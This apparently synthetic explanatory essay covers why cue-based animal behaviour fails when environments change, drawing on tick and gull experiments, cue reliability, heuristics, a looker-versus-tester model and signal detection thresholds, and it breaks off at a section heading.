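# Why behaviour that relies on evolved cues goes wrong when the environment changes

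## What is a cue, and why does behaviour depend on cues?

A cue is a feature of the surroundings that an animal can detect and respond to, such as a smell, a shine, an echo or the length of the day. Animals rely on cues because they cannot directly sense most of what decides whether they live and breed, such as whether a liquid is water, a nest site is safe or a mate is fertile. A newly hatched sea turtle, for example, finds the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on an undeveloped beach at night is over the water.

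This works as long as the cue and the thing that matters keep occurring together. On a beach with street lamps, the same crawl can take the hatchling inland. Biologists use the term evolutionary mismatch for cases where a trait that helped in past conditions does harm in present ones. To explain such failures, we first have to explain why the behaviour worked.

### Cues and targets

The target of a response is the thing or condition that made responding to the cue beneficial in the past. For the hatchling, the target is the sea and the cue is brightness. The classic example is the tick that the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) described in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*. Its target is mammalian blood, and its cues are a smell and a temperature. The eyeless female climbs to the tip of a twig and waits. When she smells butyric acid, a compound that comes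 off the skin of mammals, she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she climbs up again. Experimenters found that ticks would drink any fluid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane.

Later work shows that von Uexküll's list of cues was too short and does not hold for every tick. Ticks that lie in wait also respond to carbon dioxide, infrared radiation and vibration, according to Long, Maskell and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2*. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, showed that two species can locate a person from several metres away by radiant heat. Butyric acid attracts females of the genus *Ixodes*, but Mandal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Sensing of Volatile Organic Compounds by Haller's Structure in Ixodidae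 Tick*, found that it repelled another species, *Haemaphysalis darjeeling*. They ran that choice test only at their highest concentration, so the response to the traces on a cow's skin may differ. Even with these additional cues, a tick cannot detect a mammal as such. Butyric acid is also a common product of bacteria, so its smell can be a less direct sign of blood than von Uexküll supposed.

Gull chicks show the same gap in an animal with good eyes. A laughing gull chick gets food, such as half-digested fish, by pecking at the parent's bill. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962) reports field experiments in which Jack Hailman showed chicks painted cardboard heads. The chicks averaged 19.2 pecks a minute at a plain complete head, 7.1 at a bill with no head and 1.1 at a head with no bill, though none of these models offered food. When he added a white blob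 of imitation food to a more detailed head, pecking fell from 23.3 a minute to 1.9. That drop is weak evidence of how chicks respond to food, because the test used only nine chicks, the blob seemed to frighten them, and black-headed gull chicks in another researcher's experiments pecked more when the bill carried red imitation food. The experiments do establish that a cardboard bill is enough to set off the pecking.

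### Reliability

A cue is useful to the extent that it goes along with its target. The reliability of a cue is the probability that the target is present, given that the cue is present, in a stated environment:

reliability = P(target present | cue present)

where the upright bar stands for "given". The table below applies this to a tick on a twig. The counts are invented, and each row covers 1,000 moments in one wood.

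| Environment | Smell, mammal below | Smell, no mammal | No smell, mammal below | No smell, no mammal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood with many deer | 90 | 10 | 30 | 870 | 0.90 |
| Same wood, few deer | 9 | 11 | 3 | 977 | 0.45 |
| Many deer, plus a campsite with sweaty clothes on the bushes | 90 | 210 | 30 | 670 | 0.30 |

In the first wood, the tick smells butyric acid at 100 of the 1,000 moments, and there is a mammal below at 90 of those. The smell's reliability is therefore 90/100, or 0.90. This reliability bears on whether the tick should let go when it smells the acid. It differs from the probability that a mammal produces a detectable smell, which is 90/120, or 0.75.

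Deer are scarcer in the second row. Each deer is as likely to give off the smell as before, and the smell turns up without a deer at about the same rate, but reliability halves because a larger share of the smells are now false alarms. In the third row there are as many deer as in the first, but the campers have brought a lookalike, something that carries the cue without being the target. The tick and the chemical are identical in all three rows, yet the cue's reliability differs, so the statement "butyric acid is a reliable cue" is incomplete unless it specifies an environment.

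### Natural selection as a filter on results

Suppose ticks in an ancestral population differed slightly in which smells made them drop. Those that dropped at the smell of butyric acid would land on mammals more often, feed more often and lay more eggs, and their offspring would inherit the tendency. After enough generations, nearly every tick would drop at butyric acid, without any tick needing a notion of mammals or eggs. Natural selection acts only on results that have already occurred, so a response spreads if it led to more surviving offspring in the conditions that ancestors met. Objects that no ancestor met, such as a camper's shirt, had no effect on this selection, so there is no reason to expect the response to exclude them.

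Animals rely on cues because they cannot directly sense which action would leave them the most descendants, and the outcome usually comes too late to learn from. The tick is an extreme case. By von Uexküll's account, she has one meal of blood, then drops to the earth, lays her eggs and dies, so she could not learn from a mistake about blood. Even an animal that tried to calculate the best action would need cues to supply the information. A cleverer animal can combine more cues or check one against another, but it has no other source of information.

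In *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that confusing the survival value of an instinctive act with the animal's own purpose had done a good deal of harm. A man who gathers wood and lays a fire has the fire in mind throughout, but Lorenz argued that an animal carrying out an instinctive sequence need not have any such goal in mind, or even perceive that its successive acts involve the same object. Each act need only start in response to a few stimuli that are characteristic of the right situation.

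"The right situation" here means right by the standard of past conditions, which varied. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, defined the "ancestral environment" of a response statistically, as the range of conditions under which selection shaped it, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected reproduction. The phrase therefore doesn't refer to a particular savannah at a particular date, as readers tend to imagine. Two responses in one animal can have different ancestral environments if one is much older than the other.

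If the tick's ancestors spent four fifths of their time in woods like the first in the table and one fifth in woods like the second, the pooled reliability of the smell was 0.88, barely below the figure for the good woods alone. The poor woods lower the pooled figure only slightly, partly because the ancestors were seldom there and partly because the smell was rare there, and the campsite does not affect it. How strong a smell should be before a tick lets go depends on how harmful each of the two possible errors is, as well as on reliability.

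### Sign stimuli

Three research traditions have studied this kind of behaviour, largely using different terms. The oldest is ethology, the biological study of behaviour that Lorenz and the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen built up from the 1930s. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviews the early experiments and gives their central finding, that innate behaviour is always a response to only a few parts of a situation, even when the animal's sense organs receive the rest. Tinbergen called these parts sign stimuli. A robin holding a territory will attack a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. A male stickleback attacks crude models with red undersides much more intensely than lifelike ones without the red, and a male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback responded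 the same way.

Lorenz compared the sign stimulus to a key and the animal's receptive mechanism to a lock. The lock should be simple, but specific enough that chance events seldom open it. How specific it must be depends on what else the animal encounters. Lorenz's tame jackdaws would attack him when he held one of their flock in his hand, and he discovered by accident that they attacked just as furiously when he carried a wet black bathing suit. Anything black, glistening and dangling would provoke them. Lorenz remarked that this hardly matters to a wild jackdaw, because in nature a black dangling thing in the grip of another creature is almost always a jackdaw in trouble. The simple rule was highly reliable where it evolved, and a more discriminating one would have gained the birds next to nothing.

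He also noticed that when an animal responds to another member of its species, selection can shape both the signal and the response. Nestlings can evolve bright marks at the corners of the mouth, and their parents can evolve to feed them in response to those marks. Selection does not give minnows marks to help pike recognise them, so pike have to rely on a feature minnows already have, their quick silvery flash, which an angler can imitate with a piece of tin.

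Some of the founding evidence was shakier than textbooks suggest. Herring gull chicks are famous for preferring a red patch on the parent's bill, but in Tinbergen's original data a black patch drew more pecks. He thought the chicks had tired of the red model because he had shown it more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without running the corrected experiment. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions in *Tinbergen revisited* and found that red did come first when all the models appeared equally often, as he had suspected. The assumption that such responses are simply inborn has held up less well. Colin Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, recounts that critics attacked it and that Tinbergen largely gave way. An experiment in Tinbergen's own review had already pointed to a role for learning, which had narrowed the courtship response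 of male cichlid fish. A male reared in isolation would court a silvery ball, whereas males with ordinary experience never courted any model, however accurate. Here, a cue-based strategy is any rule of the form "when the cue is present, do this", whether the animal inherited it, learned it or did some of each.

### Uncertain cues and simple rules

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, distinguished the distal object, which is out in the world, from the proximal cues that reach the senses. In 1935 he and Edward Tolman described the link between the two as equivocal, meaning not fully dependable. In Brunswik's lens model, cues spread out from the object and the organism combines them into a judgement, as a lens focuses rays. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Bernhard Wolf, 2005) treats the use of cues to select vital distal matters as central to the model.

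In a 1955 study that the Brunswik Society (2025) uses as its example, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard test was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. In the model, the shortfall can have two sources: the inkblot features may track IQ poorly, or the clinician may use them poorly. Brunswik called how well a feature tracks IQ its ecological validity. This measure is closely related to reliability and is also specific to an environment, but it is a correlation rather than a probability.

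Decisions based on a few cues can be more accurate than decisions based on more information. Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer, psychologists who study how people and animals decide with little information, open *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000) with a procedure for sorting heart attack patients by risk, using at most three yes-or-no questions. If systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the patient is at high risk. If it has not, and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For older patients, the classification depends on whether their heartbeat is abnormally fast. Although the procedure ignores most of the available measurements, it classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that used them. Todd and Gigerenzer call a simple rule ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment in which someone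 uses it.

Cues have the obvious advantages of being quick and easy to use. To measure a crack in a rock as a possible nest, an ant runs around inside it laying a scent trail, leaves, then returns and runs around again. The more often it crosses its old trail, the smaller the cavity. Gigerenzer and Brighton report in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that halving the area raised the number of crossings by a factor of 1.96, close to the doubling expected if crossings were inversely proportional to area.

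The less obvious advantage is accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a rule, take-the-best, for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It goes through yes-or-no cues (does the city have a top-division football team?) in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and ignores the rest. A cue's validity is the proportion of the inferences it makes possible that are correct. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting and adding evidence, used 7.7 and predicted new cases less accurately. Regression was better only at fitting the cases used to estimate its weights. A method that estimates many weights from limited data partly fits chance patterns that do not recur in new data.

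Teppo Felin and Jan Koenderink object that this whole approach starts from a ready-made list of cues. Real surroundings contain indefinitely many features, argue Felin and Koenderink (2022), in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*, and which of them an organism notices depends on the organism and on what it is looking for. That seems right, and it is a serious difficulty for a person facing a new kind of problem. It is less of one for inherited responses, where past selection has already settled much of what the animal notices. The tick picks butyric acid out of its surroundings as a gourmet picks the raisins out of a cake, in the comparison that von Uexküll draws in a newer translation of his book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*. (He would not have welcomed the Darwinian explanation, since he rejected Darwinian biology.)

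A more important limit for understanding environmental change is that the contests between simple rules and regression tested each method only in the environment it was fitted to. The researchers fitted each method to one half of a data set and tested it on the other half, so the cases were new but the relation between cues and targets was the same. Todd and Gigerenzer also claim that simple rules are robust to environmental change, and a rule that fits fewer chance patterns in its training cases should do somewhat better in a new environment. But a rule that stops at the first cue has no other cue to correct it if that cue stops tracking the target.

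## What does a liquid that only looks like water show?

Even in a wood full of deer, one in ten of the smells the tick detected was a false alarm. Suppose instead that a cue had never failed. Wherever an animal's ancestors lived, every liquid that looked like water was water, so the cue's reliability was exactly 1. Then a harmful liquid that looks the same appears. This thought experiment shows what natural selection can and cannot build into a response. It resembles the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where a different chemical has all the familiar properties of water, but Putnam designed Twin Earth to answer a question about what words refer to, as Tobia, Newman and Knobe explain in *Water is and is not H2O*.

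### Lookers and testers

Two kinds of animal share the ancestral pools. Lookers drink anything that looks like water. Testers, which differ from lookers by a mutation, first put a drop on their tongue and wait a moment. Every drop is water, so testers go on to drink at every pool where lookers would, and get just as much. The only difference that can affect how many offspring they leave is the disadvantage of testing, such as the time it takes and the longer exposure to predators at the waterhole. Lookers leave slightly more offspring, and over the generations testers become rare.

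In those pools, relying on looks is the better strategy. Xue, Sartori and Leibler (2019), in *Geometry of Environment-to-Phenotype Mapping*, calculated which responses make a population grow fastest in a changing environment. When cues were accurate and sensing did little to slow growth, the best response was to follow the cues.

Now a clear, poisonous liquid begins to collect in some of the hollows, and the lookers drink it. Their eyes and brains work exactly as before. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* likewise assumes, in its model of timing, that members of a population keep using their old response to the cue until the population evolves or adjusts. Testers would have refused the poison, but few, if any, are left.

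The tester would also have refused the poison in the ancestral pools, but there was never any there, so no animal ever left more offspring because it could refuse it. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) write in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* that natural selection "only discriminates between phenotypes that are expressed", where a phenotype is the body and behaviour that an organism actually develops.

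### How common must lookalikes be before testing pays?

A cue that never fails is an extreme case, and real water has occasional lookalikes. To find out how many it would take to make testing worthwhile, we can measure everything in drinks, so that an ordinary drink of water is worth 1. Let k be the cost of testing one pool, q the share of pools that hold a lookalike, and L the harm from drinking a lookalike rather than walking away. A looker loses L at a share q of the pools, which averages qL per pool. A tester pays k at every pool and, if the test never errs, loses nothing else. Testing therefore pays when

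qL > k, or equivalently q > k/L.

If a test does as much harm as losing a hundredth of a drink (k = 0.01) and a lookalike does as much harm as losing twenty drinks (L = 20), the break-even share is 0.01/20 = 0.0005, or one pool in 2,000. The table gives the losses, in drinks, over 10,000 pools.

| Share of pools that are lookalikes | Lookalikes met | Looker's loss | Tester's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
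| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |

The argument therefore holds even when the cue is imperfect. In the second row, the poison occasionally harms the ancestors, but selection still favours lookers because they would lose five times as much by testing as they do to poisoning. If lookalikes then rise to one pool in 100, lookers lose twenty times as much as they would by testing.

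The break-even share of lookalikes falls as the harm from drinking one rises. If drinking a lookalike kills an animal that would otherwise have had 10,000 more drinks, L is 10,000 and testing is worthwhile once lookalikes exceed one pool in a million. Wrongly rejecting good water raises the break-even share. A tester that makes this mistake at one in 100 good pools loses about another hundredth of a drink per pool. That doubles the loss from testing and, at the earlier value of L, raises the break-even share to about one in 1,000.

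An animal could instead become more cautious and drink less readily, without testing anything. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, which models how prey detect predators, distinguishes this kind of shift in bias from better discrimination, which requires more metabolic energy. Extra caution doesn't help when another liquid looks exactly like water, because the animal then avoids the same proportion of good pools as bad ones.

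If testing used no time, energy or other resources, it could never hurt on average, since an animal can always ignore what it learns. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* starts from a proof that information acquired without using resources never lowers an organism's expected reproductive success, then examines what changes when acquiring it does use them. It is uncertain how much fitness organisms usually lose by acquiring information. The nearest measurements concern plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to develop or behave differently in different conditions. Rago and colleagues report that experiments have found no loss of fitness from plasticity itself for the vast majority of traits, and *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* describes the losses as typically small. Those findings may not apply to a test that takes time at every pool. Even if they do, a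 smaller loss from testing lowers the break-even point but does not remove it. At k = 0.001, lookalikes would still have to exceed one pool in 20,000 for testing to be worthwhile.

### Small advantages and chance

Testing is not guaranteed to spread even when lookalikes exceed the break-even share. Suppose they make up one pool in 1,900, slightly more than that share. Testers then gain 20/1,900 − 0.01, or about 0.0005 of a drink per pool. If offspring increase in proportion to water drunk, that is a reproductive advantage of about 0.05 per cent.

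A new mutation starts in one animal, which may die young for reasons unrelated to water. In a population of 100 animals with two copies of each gene, a mutation with no effect has a one-in-200 chance of taking over by luck. The tester's advantage raises that to roughly one in 180. In a very large population, selection is decisive once testers are common, but a new mutation with this advantage has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming common. Because of these random changes in gene frequency, called genetic drift, the ancestral share of lookalikes may have to be well above the break-even before we should expect to find testers.

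Timing also matters, because the calculation assumes that lookalikes are spread evenly over the generations. If they came in outbreaks, testers would have to survive the periods in between. Suppose testers and lookers start out equally common, and a test that uses 1 per cent of an animal's water also reduces its number of offspring by 1 per cent. After 100 generations without lookalikes, there would be about 37 testers for every 100 lookers. After 1,000 generations, there would be about one tester for every 23,000 lookers, so a population of 10,000 would probably have no testers left when the next outbreak came.

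### Three claims about selection

The story of the lookers combines three claims that need different support, though it can seem to establish a single broad conclusion, that future conditions don't affect selection.

One claim is that selection cannot favour one strategy over another if their results have never differed. This is true almost by definition, but the results include any loss of offspring caused by testing, so the claim strictly applies only when testing causes no such loss. With k at zero and no lookalikes, lookers and testers leave equal numbers of offspring on average, and drift determines the mix. Testers could persist for a long time, so the claim gives no reason to expect only lookers in the population when the poison appears.

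We can expect that only if we also assume that selection favours whichever of two otherwise equally successful strategies uses fewer resources. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) reaches a related conclusion for perception. Where greater accuracy takes more memory, it predicts that organisms in increasingly complex environments will distinguish "minimal confounds, but no more". Predators, for example, should evolve to tell toxic prey from edible prey, but should tend not to distinguish between very similar toxic species.

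Rago and colleagues watched this kind of economising happen in a simulation. Each of their organisms had a single trait, whose value was

P = a + bC

where C is a cue from the environment, a is the part of the trait that stays the same whatever the cue, and b is how strongly the organism responds to the cue. There were ten possible environments, each with its own cue and its own best value of the trait. The simulation deducted a cost for responsiveness, so any given trait value was cheaper to reach through a alone.

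When the environment changed every 4,000 generations, the population adapted to each new one in two stages. It first evolved towards the best trait value, partly by becoming more responsive to the cue. Once the trait reached that value, selection removed the responsiveness, which lowered fitness, until b averaged zero, and the population had to adapt again after the next change. When the environment changed every generation, the population evolved the ideal responsiveness and kept it, because there was too little time between changes for selection to remove it. This happened even though each individual lived in only one environment and had lower fitness because of flexibility it never used. Whether selection removes responsiveness thus depends on how long it goes unused, as well as on how much it lowers fitness.

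An unused ability can also disappear when losing it brings no benefit, because mutations damage it and nothing removes the damaged versions. Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, studied a wasp whose larvae grow up inside other insects. Daughters of the same mother made fat as adults if they had developed in lean fruit flies, but switched fat production off if they had developed in fat ones. The researchers then simulated populations of 10,000 with a similar genetic switch, which carried no disadvantage, in surroundings so rich in fat that the switch should always be off. If variable conditions never returned, the switch's responses to those conditions fell to 50 per cent correct, no better than a switch stuck in one position. If variable conditions returned about once every 100 generations,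 performance dropped quickly at first but later recovered to more than 90 per cent, because the surviving switches had become harder for mutations to break. With a return about once every 1,000 generations, it recovered to more than 75 per cent. Occasional use can therefore preserve a safeguard that imposes little burden for much longer than the 1 per cent disadvantage in the earlier calculation would allow.

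Experiments on living populations suggest that unused plasticity is often lost slowly. *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations* compared freshly caught fruit flies with a population kept in the laboratory for more than 100 generations. Average performance differed in nearly every trait, but the laboratory flies were clearly less plastic only in development time. In *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, 400 generations of fluctuating conditions made algae about 1.7 times as plastic as their ancestors. Under one stable regime, plasticity stayed the same in 12 lineages and rose in four. Under another, it fell in 10 of 16, though stalled growth in the ancestors may explain that fall. A few hundred generations is short in evolutionary terms, so these results do not contradict the simulations, but they mean that a safeguard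 such as plasticity can outlast the conditions that made it useful.

The remaining claim is that selection does not prepare organisms for what has not happened. This is true in the sense that selection acts only on past results. But selected responses can still work in new conditions, and often do, although people commonly take the claim to mean that such responses will always fail there.

### When old responses work in new conditions

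A response may handle a new case by luck. Suppose the ancestors of our animal sometimes came across brine that looked like fresh water, and evolved to spit out anything salty. Their descendants will reject the new poison if it happens to taste salty, even though no ancestor ever met it, but will drink it if it is tasteless.

This kind of luck is more likely when past conditions varied widely, because the animals then have more defences that might happen to apply. In the simulation by Rago and colleagues, rapid change produced organisms that did well in every environment within the range they had experienced. The evidence from living animals is less clear. In *Plasticity is a locally adapted trait with consequences for ecological dynamics*, wild mites lost plasticity during their first 18 weeks in the laboratory whether conditions were constant, periodic or random. Plasticity in age then recovered,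 most strongly in the periodic and random treatments, but plasticity in size did not. The experiment had only two populations per treatment at each time point, so it provides little evidence about why the traits differed.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, asked when past selection makes a population better at producing forms it has never been selected to produce. They simulated a network of genes that raise or lower one another's activity, turning an embryo's starting pattern into an adult. The adults resembled insects with four body features, such as forewings or antennae, each with two useful states. Eight combinations of those states made up a family of target forms. The researchers selected for only three of the eight, switching from one to the next at fixed intervals, and then ran the evolved network from thousands of random starting patterns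 to see which forms it tended to produce.

| Conditions during evolution | Forms that the evolved network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise form that matches none of the three targets |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | The three past targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| Target changes every 2 million generations | The first two targets |
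| Target changes every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | Mostly past targets, with new members somewhat more often than without noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours weak connections between genes | Much the same as with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours few connections between genes | All eight members of the family |

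Varied past conditions were therefore not enough, and no rate of change on its own produced the whole family. At a moderate rate, without noise or penalties on connections, the population's fit to the full family improved at first and then worsened, while its fit to the three past targets kept improving. Statisticians call this overfitting, the same problem that made multiple regression less accurate than take-the-best on new cases. With only three examples, some features happened to occur together, and the network came to produce them together. Noise delayed the overfitting, and a penalty on strong connections limited it. A penalty that favoured few connections removed the accidental links between features but kept the links within each feature, which were the same in every target. The penalty had to be moderate, because a high one stopped the network from learning anything.

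A penalty helped in the simulation, whereas the penalty on testing left the lookers at the pools defenceless. In both cases, it removed whatever had not been useful enough in the past to outweigh it. The simulation lost its reliance on coincidences that did not hold for the rest of the family, while the lookers lost a test that no ancestor had needed. Whether such a penalty helps in a new environment depends on which past regularities still hold there.

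The simulation also tested economy on a problem that suited it. The new targets were fresh combinations of features that selection had already shaped, and the features could vary independently, which is where Kouvaris and colleagues expected a preference for few connections to work best. They also measured which forms a population would tend to produce for selection to work on, rather than how well an individual copes when it first meets something new. In a further run, they gave populations up to 2,500 generations to reach each target, and those with few connections adapted much faster, which could help the lookers' descendants but not the first animal to drink the poison.

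Better generalisation would not have saved that animal either. The link between looking like water and being water held at every ancestral pool, rather than appearing by chance in a small sample, so a response that fitted the past perfectly would still have relied on it.

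## How does natural selection set the response to an uncertain cue?

The ancestral pools were an easy case because nearly everything there that looked like water was water. Most cues are less dependable. A distant gleam can come from a pond, wet rock or a salt crust, and ponds gleam strongly at some hours and hardly at all at others. An animal that relies on such a cue will sometimes walk to dry ground and sometimes walk past water. Unless its senses improve, it can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other, and selection acts on the balance between them. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists adopted to study perception, shows which balance works best.

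### The threshold rule

Let p be the share of encounters in which the target is present. Responding to the target brings a gain B, and responding when there is no target brings a loss C, where we measure both against doing nothing. If the animal detects a cue of reliability r, the target is present with probability r. By responding, the animal gains rB − (1 − r)C on average, which is better than nothing when

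r/(1 − r) > C/B.

Reliability depends on how common the target is as well as on the cue itself, which is why the tick's cue became less reliable when deer were scarce. Bayes' theorem separates these two influences:

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × P(cue | target)/P(cue | no target).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times likelier the cue is when the target is present than when it is absent. Combining the two lines gives the rule, which is to respond when

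P(cue | target)/P(cue | no target) > ((1 − p)/p) × (C/B).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It falls when the target is common or when the gain is large compared with the loss, so weaker cues are enough to justify a response.

An animal lives in a wet region, where water is present at nine in ten of the spots it could investigate (p = 0.9). A drink is worth 10 units and a wasted trip loses 5, so the threshold is (0.1/0.9) × (5/10), or about 0.06. The animal should go even to a spot whose gleam is ten times as common over dry ground as over water, because dry ground is so rare. If a drought leaves water at only three spots in ten, the threshold rises to (0.7/0.3) × (5/10), or about 1.17. The animal should then go only if the gleam is more than about 1.17 times as common over water as over dry ground.

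The following table gives invented figures for four strengths of gleam.

| Gleam | Share of water spots | Share of dry spots | Likelihood ratio | Go in the wet region? | Go in the drought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very faint | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.025 | No | No |
| Faint | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The two thresholds differ only in how they treat a faint gleam. A spot with a faint gleam has a 73 per cent chance of holding water in the wet region and an 11 per cent chance in the drought. The results over 1,000 spots are as follows.

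| Conditions | Animal goes to | Trips to water | Wasted trips | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet region | Faint gleams or stronger | 891 | 60 | 8,610 |
| Wet region | Moderate gleams or stronger | 810 | 30 | 7,950 |
| Drought | Faint gleams or stronger | 297 | 420 | 870 |
| Drought | Moderate gleams or stronger | 270 | 210 | 1,650 |

An animal that keeps its old threshold in the drought responds far too readily. It makes more wasted trips than useful ones and gains about half of what it could. (The example holds B and C constant, which is a simplification. If drought made each drink worth three times as much, the threshold would be about 0.39 instead of 1.17, though the animal should still ignore faint gleams.)

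The animal could raise its threshold if it had some sign that p had changed. In nature, recent experience often provides one, because food and other resources tend to occur in clumps. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues write that many animals search intensively around a spot where they have just found something. They suggest that the same expectation leads people to see winning streaks in sequences of independent events, and experiments with computerised foraging and gambling tasks largely support this suggestion. They also warn that finding one adaptive explanation for a bias does not rule out others. Adjusting the threshold to recent experience works only if recent success still predicts the next success.

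Adjusting the threshold doesn't help with a perfect lookalike. If a poisonous liquid shows each strength of gleam exactly as often as water does, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every strength. If poison is the only alternative to water, the rule then gives the same answer for every pool, because the ratio being compared with the threshold is always 1. With the earlier values of B and C, the animal should drink from every pool if nine in ten are water, and from none if three in ten are.

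### When one error is worse than the other

The ratio C/B has a large effect on how often an animal should be wrong. Suppose that running from a predator gains 100 units and running from a gust of wind loses one unit of feeding time. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 101. If the chance were exactly 1 in 101, an animal that ran at every rustle would run for nothing 100 times for each time it escaped a predator, and would do as well as one that stayed put. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle use the name error management for the idea that selection favours frequent, less harmful errors if they prevent rare, more harmful ones.

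Frequent false alarms therefore do not show that an animal overestimates danger. It might correctly estimate a 2 per cent chance that a predator is present and run anyway. Selection could also have produced this behaviour by making the animal overestimate the chance, and counting how often it runs does not show which is true.

The harm an error does also depends on whether the animal can discover it in time. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why most people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms, although both can kill. They imagine a swamp where one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fatal snakebite and the rest pass without any sign of a snake, and a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest seriously ill. One meal is twice as dangerous as one crossing. But someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will almost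 certainly fall ill, realise the mistake and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will keep crossing it, and has a 63 per cent chance of being dead after 1,000 crossings. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that selection should produce the most stubborn fears where people could underestimate a danger and not find out before it killed them. The probabilities are invented, so the example explains how such a difference could arise but is not evidence that it did arise this way.

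Real animals usually have more than two options. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, extend signal detection theory to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore something. They use this to predict which animals will make mistakes in new conditions and how severe those mistakes will be. An animal may fail to use a good new resource as well as approach a harmful one. A threshold that suited past conditions can therefore also leave an animal too cautious, for instance when a food that used to be mostly poisonous becomes mostly safe.

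### Why selection gives animals desires for food and sex

Thresholds evolve through their effects on offspring, but people choosing a meal seldom think about offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people want anything other than descendants, if only descendants count in evolution. They answer that people have imperfect information about what leads to descendants.

In their model, an agent decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal, and then either succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, or fails. The agent values success at 1. Selection can also give it a liking for the act of eating, with a value of y. The agent estimates how much eating would change its chance of success, and we can call this estimate d. It eats when

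d + y > 0.

If the agent's estimates were accurate, the best value of y would be zero. The agent would already eat whenever eating helped, so a liking for food could only lead it to eat when it shouldn't. But if its estimates are wrong in the cases where it is nearly undecided, a suitable value of y can correct for the errors.

In one of their examples, the agent's chance of success if it eats varies between 0 and 1, and the agent knows this chance every time. If it does not eat, its chance is always one third, but its estimate of that chance is useless. The estimate is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 1, and the agent takes it at face value. An agent with no liking for food succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best liking for food, y = 1/3, raises this to 52.5 per cent, while an agent that knew both chances would reach 55.6 per cent. The liking therefore makes up for a little under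 half of what the agent loses through poor information.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is far harder for selection to give an animal better information than to change what it likes. If carrots are good for an animal, a mutation that makes it like carrots slightly more can spread, however complicated the chemistry. Evolving a brain that already understands vitamin A and its effects on the body would take trial and error over a vastly larger set of possible changes. The animal cannot learn this for itself either, because it would not live long enough to work out which nutrients lead to healthy births.

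The strength of a desire need not reflect how beneficial the act is on average. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the true benefit of eating is a + bd, where d is the agent's estimate of the benefit and b measures how closely the true benefit follows that estimate. The best liking for food is then y = a/b. If a is 0.1, y should be 0.2 when b is 0.5, but 1 when b is 0.1, which is as much as the agent values success itself. The worse the agent's information, the more strongly a desire should override it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot choose to stop blinking for more than a few seconds, since they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that it would be wise.

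The same reasoning explains why a desire might depend on what is within reach. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a particular trip but poor information about the chance of famine next year. Selection should then leave the decision to hunt largely to his judgement, but give him a strong urge to eat meat that is already in front of him. In a numerical example with two such situations, the best bonus for accepting the option is 1/8 when it is out of sight and 3/8 when it is at hand. The extra quarter is felt as discomfort at leaving it. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore treat temptation as a useful trait that selection could have produced in ancestral conditions, not only as a product of modern life.

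All these results depend on the assumption that the agent must use a single rule to turn every kind of information into an estimate. Some such restriction is plausible, since no brain could hold a separate rule for every situation. But the model calculates how strong each desire should be under this restriction, and does not test whether human desires have those strengths.

### Fixed and learned responses

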